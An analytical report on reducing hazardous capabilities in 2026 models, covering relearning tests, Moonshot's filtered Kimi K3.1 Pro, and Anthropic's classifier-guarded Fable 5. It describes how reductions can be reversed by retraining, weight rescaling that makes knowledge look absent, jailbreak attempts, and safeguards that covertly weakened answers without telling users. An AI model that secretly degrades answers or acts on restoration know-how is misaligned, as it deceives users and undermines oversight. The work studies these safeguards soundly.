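A model may relearn slowly because its general ability is damaged. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The version made with RMU regained 27 percentage points on hazardous biology and hacking questions. Some others regained very little, but their general ability had already collapsed, so they would have struggled to relearn anything. A relearning curve should therefore come with the model's scores on the capabilities it was meant to keep.

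A developer can also slow relearning without removing anything. Rosati and colleagues rescaled some of the weights in the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model while keeping its outputs unchanged. The unfiltered model then learned the hazardous material more slowly than the filtered model, though it had started out knowing more. In one comparison, it ended at 42.7% on held-out questions, while a filtered model they had also rescaled reached 54.0%.

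They explain mathematically how this can happen. If the developer filters out all of the harmful data, the weights carry no information about that particular sample. But how easily the model can learn the sample later depends on how training arranged the weights, and related knowledge from harmless text can help. So how quickly further training brings out a capability does not reliably show whether it was absent or only hidden.

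This also affects how to read a relearning ratio well above 1. Glarou and Jaggi found that suppressing knowledge during pretraining, on top of filtering, made it substantially harder to restore than filtering alone did. A model can't have less than no knowledge of a subject, so the difference probably reflects some added resistance to learning as well as the loss of any knowledge the filter had missed. That resistance helps a developer worried about misuse while it lasts, but if it comes from a trick such as rescaling, somebody who understands the trick may be able to reverse it.

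A tester can partly check whether the reduced model is slow to learn in general by teaching it and the control an unrelated subject that is new to both. If the reduced model is slow at that too, its slow recovery on the target is only weak evidence that the capability is gone. Repeating the retraining with many different settings would also help, since a change to the weights may make retraining fail with some settings but not others.

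### Open-book tests

Relearning curves measure what is in the weights, but a user can also give the model the missing material or let the model search for it. A tester can check for this by asking the same questions without documents (closed book) and with them (open book). A much higher open-book score, as with O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, suggests that a model lacks the facts but can still use them when they are supplied.

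The open-book test is less conclusive when the documents don't help. The models with circuit breaking couldn't use the summaries at first, but they could after fine-tuning, so the ability had only been blocked. A good score can also mislead. O'Brien and colleagues had the questions written so that the summary would make them trivial for a non-expert. Their models only had to find a fact in a passage about viruses, which is much easier than working out why an experiment failed.

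The results for gpt-oss suggest that documents help much less with hacking than with biology. Access to a web browser accounted for a good part of the retrained model's improvement in biology. In hacking competitions, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing found something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early on a promising approach. Training on 264 competition problems produced only a slight gain, within the margin of error. Without hints, neither it nor o3 solved any of the tasks in simulated computer networks.

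A test for missing skill should give the model documents that supply the background but not the answer. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench comes close to this. PhD biologists wrote down 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online. For each procedure, they described three experiments that had failed because of a mistake in one step, and the model had to explain the failure. A developer could give the full and reduced models the same textbooks and run this kind of test on both. If the reduced model still did worse, it would probably be missing skill, or background that it couldn't pick up from reading. Retraining both models could then show whether the loss was lasting.

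## What have developers reduced in released models, and at what cost?

In 2026, some developers tried to reduce hacking ability in large models before releasing them. This is harder than removing knowledge of Spanish or virology, because developers have to preserve programming ability, which is much of what customers use these models for. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, published the most useful figures, for its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

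### Two closed models from Anthropic

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities, meaning to reduce them more than its other abilities. This is the aim of a directed reduction, but the statement doesn't include the method or the results.

Comparing Opus 4.7 with its predecessor, Opus 4.6, can mislead readers about the effect of the reduction. If the newer model codes much better but hacks about as well, the reduction may have held hacking back, or the new training may just have helped coding more. Only Anthropic could tell which, by comparing models that differ only in the reduction.

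For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic apparently used a simpler method, which was to leave out training on cyber tasks. The model keeps the skill it already has but doesn't gain whatever that training would have added. Moonshot's figures give some idea of how large that gain might be.

### How well Kimi K3 could hack

Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 within a week. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives an outside measure of the cyber capabilities that K3.1 Pro started from.

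One of their tests was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and records how far the model gets towards a working attack. The first milestones are reaching the faulty code and reproducing a crash. The last is arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run any code the attacker chooses.

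K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at hacking until then, scored 24%. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top US models averaged 76.2%. K3 didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20, so K3's 32% must have come from the earlier milestones.

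The other test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Real networks would be harder, because this one had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

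UK AISI and CAISI also found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting these attacks. So Moonshot's starting point for the next version was a model well behind the leading models but already able to attack a small, weakly defended network.

### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task. The model's ability to find and exploit security flaws rose steadily as this training increased. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning.

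To stop the model from getting better at hacking, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages but kept the general coding tasks. This data filtering came after K3's pretraining, so K3.1 Pro presumably still has whatever K3 learned about hacking there.

Maier concludes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. This is hard to reconcile with the security tasks in its reinforcement learning, unless most of those were defensive. Maier also notes that the announcement gives no information on training data or compute. Without those details, outsiders can't tell how much material Moonshot removed or how much its filter missed. Even a few misses could matter, as they did in Rathi and Radford's experiments.

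Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. It used an in-house test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript on servers. In each task, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the software run arbitrary code with its defences on.

The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for the version without the removal and 33.3% for K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The description of the test comes from an article Maier wrote with AI help, but Constantin reports the same scores.

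### How large was the reduction?

The same two scores can make the reduction look small or large. The changes below are calculated from the published figures.

| Measure | Without the removal | Released model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 90.5% | 81.0% | 9.5 points lower, a relative loss of about 10% |
| Tasks failed | 9.5% | 19.0% | Doubled |
| Gain over K3 | 57.2 points | 47.7 points | 17% smaller |

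An attacker cares about successes and would lose only about one in ten of them, even though the failure rate doubled. The gain over K3 is probably more informative about the method. If the figures are right, about five sixths of the improvement in hacking occurred despite Moonshot's removal of the security material.

Allowing three attempts also hides some of the difference. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, a model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt would have

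success within n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

By this formula, the version without the removal would succeed on 54% of single attempts and the released model on 43%, a relative loss of about a fifth. But an attacker working in private can usually try again. The released model would need four or five attempts to match three by the other version, so the attacker would need some extra computing and time. In practice, a model tends to fail repeatedly at the same tasks, so extra attempts would probably help less than this.

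### A difference of two tasks?

News reports on the test don't give the number of tasks, but the scores strongly suggest there were 21. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, adds scores for GLM-5.3 and for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model from another Chinese company. All five known scores are consistent with a 21-task test.

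| Model | Published score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

A test with fewer than 200 tasks could give these scores only if the number of tasks was a multiple of 21. If it had 21 tasks, the measured effect of the removal is a difference of two tasks.

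A difference of two tasks could easily be luck. The pattern most favourable to Moonshot is that the released model failed the two tasks that the other version failed, plus two more. If the removal had no effect, both extra failures would fall on the released model one time in four. The evidence would be even weaker if the other version had also failed tasks that the released model passed. With 42 tasks, the chance in the best case would be one in sixteen, which is suggestive but not strong evidence.

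The removal probably had some effect, because a model should be worse at a skill it has been trained on less. But its size is very uncertain, and so is the estimate that five sixths of the improvement remained. A test with about 200 tasks would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. The rise from 7 tasks for K3 to 17 for K3.1 Pro is much harder to explain by chance.

### Did the removal damage coding?

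Nobody outside Moonshot can say how much the removal reduced general coding ability, because the published coding scores are only for the released model. The method's selectivity would be about 10 if the loss was 1%, but only about 2 if it was 5%, in which case an ordinary weaker model might do nearly as well.

Comparing K3.1 Pro with other companies' models gives a rough idea of its relative strengths. These percentage scores come from the table that IT之家 reproduced. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and DeepSWE v1.1 test coding, and the other two test exploitation.

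| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSWE v1.1 | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 65.7 | 75.5 | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.4 | 74.2 | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2 | 74.1 | 100 | 42.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.8 | 66.9 | 54.4 | 15.0 |

K3.1 Pro is about level with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on these two coding tests but well behind it on both exploitation tests, which is the pattern a developer would hope for. However, the gap in the table could mostly reflect a difference between the companies' models from before Moonshot removed anything, because K3 seems to have had a similar profile. K3 scored 56.0% on one of Moonshot's own coding tests, compared with 58.5% for Opus 5.5, and UK AISI and CAISI had found K3 far behind the leading US models at exploitation.

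The scores aren't strictly comparable either. Maier points out that the figures for competitors come from public leaderboards, other companies' publications and Moonshot's own runs. On ExploitBench, government testers measured K3's 32%, while Moonshot reported K3.1 Pro's 74.7%, so the difference isn't a reliable measure of progress.

Some independent evidence suggests that the released model is useful. Agent Arena, a public ranking, uses signals from real users' sessions, such as praise, complaints and failed commands, to estimate how much better each model is than the average. IT之家 reports that K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models and 13th overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions. Its improvement over the average was 5.1%, compared with 0.9% for K3. The removal didn't stop the new model from being more useful than the old one, but the extra training could have hidden a moderate loss.

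The most important missing score is probably the one for repairing security flaws. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, for example by letting them check old software that rarely gets a security review. Yet it removed security-related material in general, which may well have included the examples from which a model learns to find and repair flaws. Testing both versions on these tasks would show whether defenders lost more than attackers.

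### How much hacking ability is acceptable in an open model?

Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It also says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

The published scores only partly support this. The table gives no results for the closed models on Moonshot's in-house test. On ExploitBench, K3.1 Pro is clearly behind Opus 5.5 and Astra, but both came out in September 2026, less than two months before it. The best available comparison is with the top US models' July average of 76.2%. K3.1 Pro scored 74.7%, and a 1.5-point gap means little when the scores come from different testers.

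This standard also lets the permitted level rise whenever another company releases a model that is better at hacking. K3.1 Pro still solved 81% of Moonshot's difficult exploitation tasks after the reduction, and a standard based on absolute harm might have ruled out its release. Moonshot can reply that withholding one model achieves little if attackers have equally good ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is also open, did slightly better on the in-house test, though by only one task if the test had 21 tasks.

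The reply is weaker when the better models are closed. To measure the US models' full ability, UK AISI and CAISI switched off their system-level safeguards, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. An open model slightly less capable than a closed one can therefore still be the most capable model an attacker can freely use.

### After the weights appeared

Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Until then, outsiders could use the model only through Moonshot's service. Constantin and The Indian Express noted in October that nobody had independently verified the company's figures.

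Others can test the released model, but not the version without the removal. Moonshot could hardly publish that version without defeating the purpose of the removal, but it could give private access to a government institute, which could run both versions on a larger set of tasks. UK AISI and CAISI could also repeat their July tests on K3.1 Pro, which would at least show how much more capable it is than K3.

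Putting the missing practice back would require retraining the model, which most hobbyists couldn't do, at least by ordinary methods, but a state or a well-funded company could. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at full size, according to IT之家. Just holding them would take 70 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and training needs considerably more.

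Such a group would also have a good starting point. Reports of known flaws are public, a program can check whether an attack worked, and the model already succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to have successes to reward. Success isn't certain, since OpenAI gained little when it trained gpt-oss on hacking competitions, but gpt-oss was a much weaker agent. If restoring the missing practice would let the model solve only two more tasks out of 21, an attacker might not bother.

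### Tencent's Hy4 and China's draft export controls

Tencent, the Chinese technology company, appears to have kept defensive security material in the training data for its Hy4 model and left out only offensive material. In principle, this should preserve more of the adjacent capabilities than Moonshot's removal of security material in general. It may also remove less hacking ability, because an explanation of how to repair a flaw often explains how the flaw works. Tencent (2026) announced Hy4 on 4 November and promised the weights and system cards, which document a model's testing, in the following days. A useful system card would give hacking, repair and general coding scores for versions trained with and without the offensive material.

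Chinese developers may soon have legal reasons to reduce their models' cyber capabilities. In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that help find vulnerabilities, The Indian Express reports. The proposal was still open for public comment. If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, the difference between a coding model and a tool for finding vulnerabilities could become a legal question as well as a difficult technical one.

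### Why hacking is hard to separate from programming

Repairing a flaw and attacking it overlap most in the early steps, when both require reading the code, working out which assumption the programmer got wrong, and finding an input that violates it. The table compares what each requires at the milestones that ExploitBench records.

| Milestone | Repairing the flaw | Attacking through the flaw |
|---|---|---|
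| Reach the faulty code | Needed to confirm the report | Needed |
| Reproduce the crash | Needed, and useful afterwards for testing the repair | Needed |
| Read and write memory at will | Sometimes useful for judging how serious the flaw is | Usually needed |
| Take control of what the program does next | Rarely needed | Usually needed |
| Run code of one's choice | Rarely needed, except as proof | The goal |

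A developer could therefore try to reduce only the last three. K3's results in July suggest that this profile is possible, because K3 made progress on the early milestones without reaching the last one. But nobody designed K3 that way. It may have been too weak for the hardest step, in which case further general training would have enabled it to complete that step.

Moonshot's results suggest that general coding practice also improves hacking ability. The released K3.1 Pro had general coding practice without the security exercises, and it still achieved arbitrary code execution in most of the in-house tasks. Anthropic similarly attributed Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability to general improvements in the model. This is plausible, since debugging and hacking require many of the same skills.

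But the result could also come from security material that Moonshot's filter missed, or from what K3 had already learned in pretraining. Moonshot could test this by training several versions of the model, each with more of the security material removed, and measuring exploitation and repair in each. If exploitation kept falling, a more thorough filter would be worth building. If exploitation levelled off at a high score, the remaining ability would probably come from pretraining or general programming skill, and a developer could reduce it further only by changing pretraining or accepting a model that is worse at programming.

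## When is a reduced model better than a weaker model or a guarded one?

Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it meant to publish. A company that keeps its weights private has other ways to limit the same risk. It can release a generally weaker model, use classifiers to block dangerous requests to a full model, or offer the full model only to approved users.

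| | Who loses what | If the weights become public | If the choice proves wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the target capability | Every user loses the target capability and probably some adjacent ones | The reduction lasts until somebody retrains the model | The developer can restore the capability, but can't deepen the reduction in copies people already have |
| Release a generally weaker model | Every user loses some of everything | The weakness mostly lasts | The developer can release a stronger model later, but can't take back published weights |
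| Put classifiers in front of a full model | Users lose answers to the requests the classifiers block, including harmless ones | People can run the model without the classifiers | The developer can adjust the classifiers for everyone at once |
| Give the full model only to approved users | Everyone else loses the full model | Anyone can use it | The developer can admit more people or withdraw access |

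A weaker model is the least useful of the three, so a reduced model should always be compared with an ordinary weaker one. But a weaker model's limits are probably harder to undo. A reduced model is still good at everything else, and that general ability makes it easier to retrain on the missing subject. If a reduction is easy to reverse, or lowers general ability nearly as much as using a weaker model would, the weaker model may be the better choice.

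Weights can also become public through theft. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's unguarded biology capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic didn't believe that such states were prioritizing this. Still, reducing the model's capabilities would give some protection against a thief, while classifiers and approval would not.

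### One model, two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, have the same weights. The public version, Fable 5, has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, some AI development, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Mythos 5 went first, without the cybersecurity classifiers, to vetted organisations that defend important software. Anthropic has kept this arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

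When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user gets a notice. Customers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal unless they set up a fallback. Anthropic combines three of the four choices, using classifiers for the public, approval for defenders, and a weaker model for flagged requests.

Guarding a model with classifiers is more flexible than reducing it. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it planned to give some biologists a version with the biology and chemistry classifiers off and the cybersecurity ones still on. Switching classifiers off requires no new training. With a reduced model, the company would have to train the missing capability back in for each group, unless it had built the model from removable modules.

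Anthropic reports that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on its hacking tests when nobody tried to evade them. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on many different requests, and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. The classifiers seem strong, but Anthropic says breaking them is not impossible.

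### How much the classifiers block

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, gives unusually direct figures on how much guarding reduces performance. Anthropic ran several models on FrontierBench v0.1, a set of 74 hard tasks that emphasize science and engineering, such as computational biology, physics simulation and machine design. If a model had classifiers and they flagged a call, the model fell back to Opus 4.8.

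| Model | Calls flagged | Attempts affected | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 4% | 44.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42% | 26% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | 37.5% |

This isn't a hacking test, so most of the flagged work was probably harmless. Opus 4.8 scored 18.7% by itself. If Fable 5 did no better than that on the affected attempts, it must have averaged about 39% on the others, and the classifiers lowered its score by about five points. The estimate is rough because the flagged tasks may have been harder or easier than average, but five more points would have put Fable 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

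Anthropic reported that Fable 5's classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions in ordinary use. The gap between that figure and 26% matters when estimating how much the safeguards reduce the model's usefulness, because an average over all users includes many who never ask about science. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards were stricter than ideal. It had at first set Fable 5 to fall back on most biology and chemistry requests, so a biologist would have lost far more use of the model than the average customer.

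The classifiers also made Fable 5 harder to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log rather than in the answer. An evaluator who didn't search the logs would have counted Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's.

Opus 5 needed less guarding, partly because Anthropic thought it less dangerous. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that, even without training on cyber tasks, the model came close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was much worse at exploiting them. On one test using open-source programs, Opus 5 made progress on 79.4% of the targets and Mythos 5 on 80%, but Opus 5 took full control of only 4 programs, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. On a Firefox test, Opus 5 produced a working attack in 52.4% of attempts, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5.

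Anthropic let Opus 5 search source code for flaws but still blocked it from searching compiled programs, which attackers do more often. The company expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, and the share of FrontierBench attempts that classifiers affected fell by the same amount. So leaving out some training may let a company use lighter safeguards, which would make reducing a model's capabilities useful even if the model is closed.

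The evidence for this is limited. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are different models, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of leaving out cyber training. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that an early version of Opus 5 was about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking simulated company networks. That early version completed one such attack in 8 of 10 attempts. Anthropic later allowed source-code searches on the more capable Fable 5.1 as well, so the lighter rule didn't depend entirely on the model being weaker.

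### Limits that users couldn't see

At first, when Fable 5's safeguards detected a request about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, they weakened the answer without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

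Anthropic imposed the limit because it thought Fable 5 might speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards. Critics objected to both the secrecy and the limit. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access for his work in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI, a research group, argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so AI would still advance and power would become more concentrated.

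Anthropic apologised a day after the launch and agreed to make the limit visible, with flagged requests openly falling back to Opus 4.8. The company explained, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it for weaknesses, so it has to be robust. A hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic warned that the change might bring more false positives. But with the hidden version, a researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the question was hard or the safeguard had weakened the answer.

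A reduced model can have the same problem permanently. It has no separate classifier to detect the subject and show a notice, so the user may get a bad answer with no warning. For example, the medically filtered model gave bullying as the cause of botulism. A developer that chooses reduction should therefore say publicly what it tried to remove.

### The defenders' objection

Defenders object that safeguards hinder them as well as attackers. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in, the closed models Claude Opus and Fable blocked its work, according to CBS News. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team had to submit large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and that the safeguards couldn't distinguish the investigators from an attacker.

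The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. With AI assistance, the investigators finished in hours what would usually have taken days, and none of the stolen credentials in the data left the company. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) quotes the team's complaint that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy" while the safeguards blocked the investigators.

Better approval schemes could partly solve this. Anthropic has a programme that lifts some blocks for security professionals, and Anthropic says Opus 5's classifiers interfere less with incident response than Fable 5's. But a company that has just discovered a break-in may not have time to apply, and an approved user of a closed model still has to send sensitive data to somebody else. Only a model running on the company's own hardware avoids both problems.

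Technology companies made the wider case for open-weight AI on 24 July in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories that day, and Willison counted 235 by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined after the launch and Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

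The signatories accepted that open weights carry real risks but opposed a ban. They argued that defenders need models about as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks, that open models let more people find and repair flaws, and that closed models can also be breached or misused. Many of the signatories would also profit from open models, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them. Anthropic has the opposite interest, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

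The Hugging Face case strongly supports the claim that defenders sometimes need an unguarded model. But it is one successful investigation, so it provides little evidence on whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. That depends on things like how quickly organisations repair the flaws that both sides can now find.

### Published weights can't be recalled

The main reply to the defenders is that a developer can correct a closed model after a mistake but can't recall an open one. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after their release, to comply with US export controls, and restored them on 1 July after the government lifted the controls. If the weights had been public, people who had downloaded them could have kept using the models.

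This example also supports the other side. Customers lost the model for almost three weeks because of a government decision, and nobody could have taken away Hugging Face's copy of GLM-5.2 in the same way. Being able to recall a model is valuable if it turns out to be dangerous, but mistaken recalls are harmful.

Removing too little capability from an open model is harder to correct than removing too much, because the developer can publish a fuller version the next month, but a version that is too capable stays in circulation. This is a reason to start with a stronger reduction when the harm could be very large, but not for every capability, since defenders lose something each month they wait for the fuller version.

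### A simple decision rule

A developer can compare the harm that a reduction prevents with the value that it destroys. Reducing the capability is worthwhile if

r(1 − s)H > V

H is the expected harm from releasing the full model, and r is the share of that harm the reduction would prevent, after allowing for people who retrain the model. The share of misusers who would switch to an equally able model from another developer is s. V is the value that legitimate users lose, in the same units as H.

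Suppose H is 100, r is 0.5 and s is 0.8, all invented numbers. The reduction would prevent half the harm if no misusers switched, but four fifths of them do, so it prevents 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10. It is worthwhile only if legitimate users lose less than 10. That limit would be 40 if s were 0.2, and 2.5 if s were 0.95.

The same calculation can compare all four choices. Here r is the share of harm that each choice prevents, and its net benefit is r(1 − s)H − V. The next table keeps H at 100 and s at 0.8, and the other values are invented. In an open model, relearning makes the reduction less effective, and r and V are both zero for the classifiers because people can leave them out.

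| | r, closed | r, open | V | Net benefit, closed | Net benefit, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced model | 0.7 | 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Generally weaker model | 0.7 | 0.7 | 30 | −16 | −16 |
| Full model with classifiers | 0.9 | 0 | 5 (0 if open) | 13 | 0 |
| Approved users only | 0.95 | Not possible | 60 | −41 | Not possible |

With these numbers, classifiers are best for a closed model and reduction is best for an open one. If the possible harm, H, exceeds 600, the weaker model becomes the better choice for open release because its weakness is more durable. For a closed model, limiting access to approved users beats classifiers only if H exceeds 5,500. Different guesses would move these thresholds a long way, but it seems reasonable to accept restrictions that give up more of a model's benefit when the harm they prevent is very large.

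If each developer applies the rule alone, the result can be worse for everyone. Suppose V is 15 in the first example. Each developer would rightly conclude that a reduction isn't worthwhile, because so many misusers would go elsewhere that it would prevent only 10. But if all the developers of equally able models made the same reduction, s might fall to 0.1, and each reduction would prevent 45.

### Which terms has anyone measured?

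V is the easiest to study. Matched comparisons measure lost test scores, and Anthropic's figures measure blocked calls, but nobody has converted either into a value that could be compared with harm. For hacking, V should also include the attacks that defenders fail to stop because they lack the capability. These attacks could be a large part of V.

Researchers have measured parts of r. Relearning experiments estimate how long a reduction lasts, but they measure this in test scores rather than harm prevented. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the published figures cover the loss before any retraining and are apparently based on a difference of two tasks.

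There are opinions about s but no measurements. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* quotes Nick Mo, who runs a security company, as saying that open models already have similar capabilities and that limits mostly hurt legitimate customers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's slight lead over K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test suggests that a misuser could find an equally able open model. But Mo's claim was too sweeping, since UK AISI and CAISI had found in July that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading US models. And even if an alternative exists, we don't know how many misusers would know about it, be able to run it and bother to switch.

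H is mostly a guess. The trial with laboratory novices couldn't rule out a large benefit or a large hindrance from models, and a rare catastrophe might account for most of the expected harm without ever appearing in a trial.

A developer that can't estimate s can rearrange the rule to find the highest value at which the reduction still pays:

s < 1 − V/(rH)

For the open reduced model in the table, the limit is 1 − 6/50, or 0.88. The developer only has to judge whether at least 12% of misusers would fail to find or use an equally able model. That is still a guess, but it is easier to argue about than an exact value for s.
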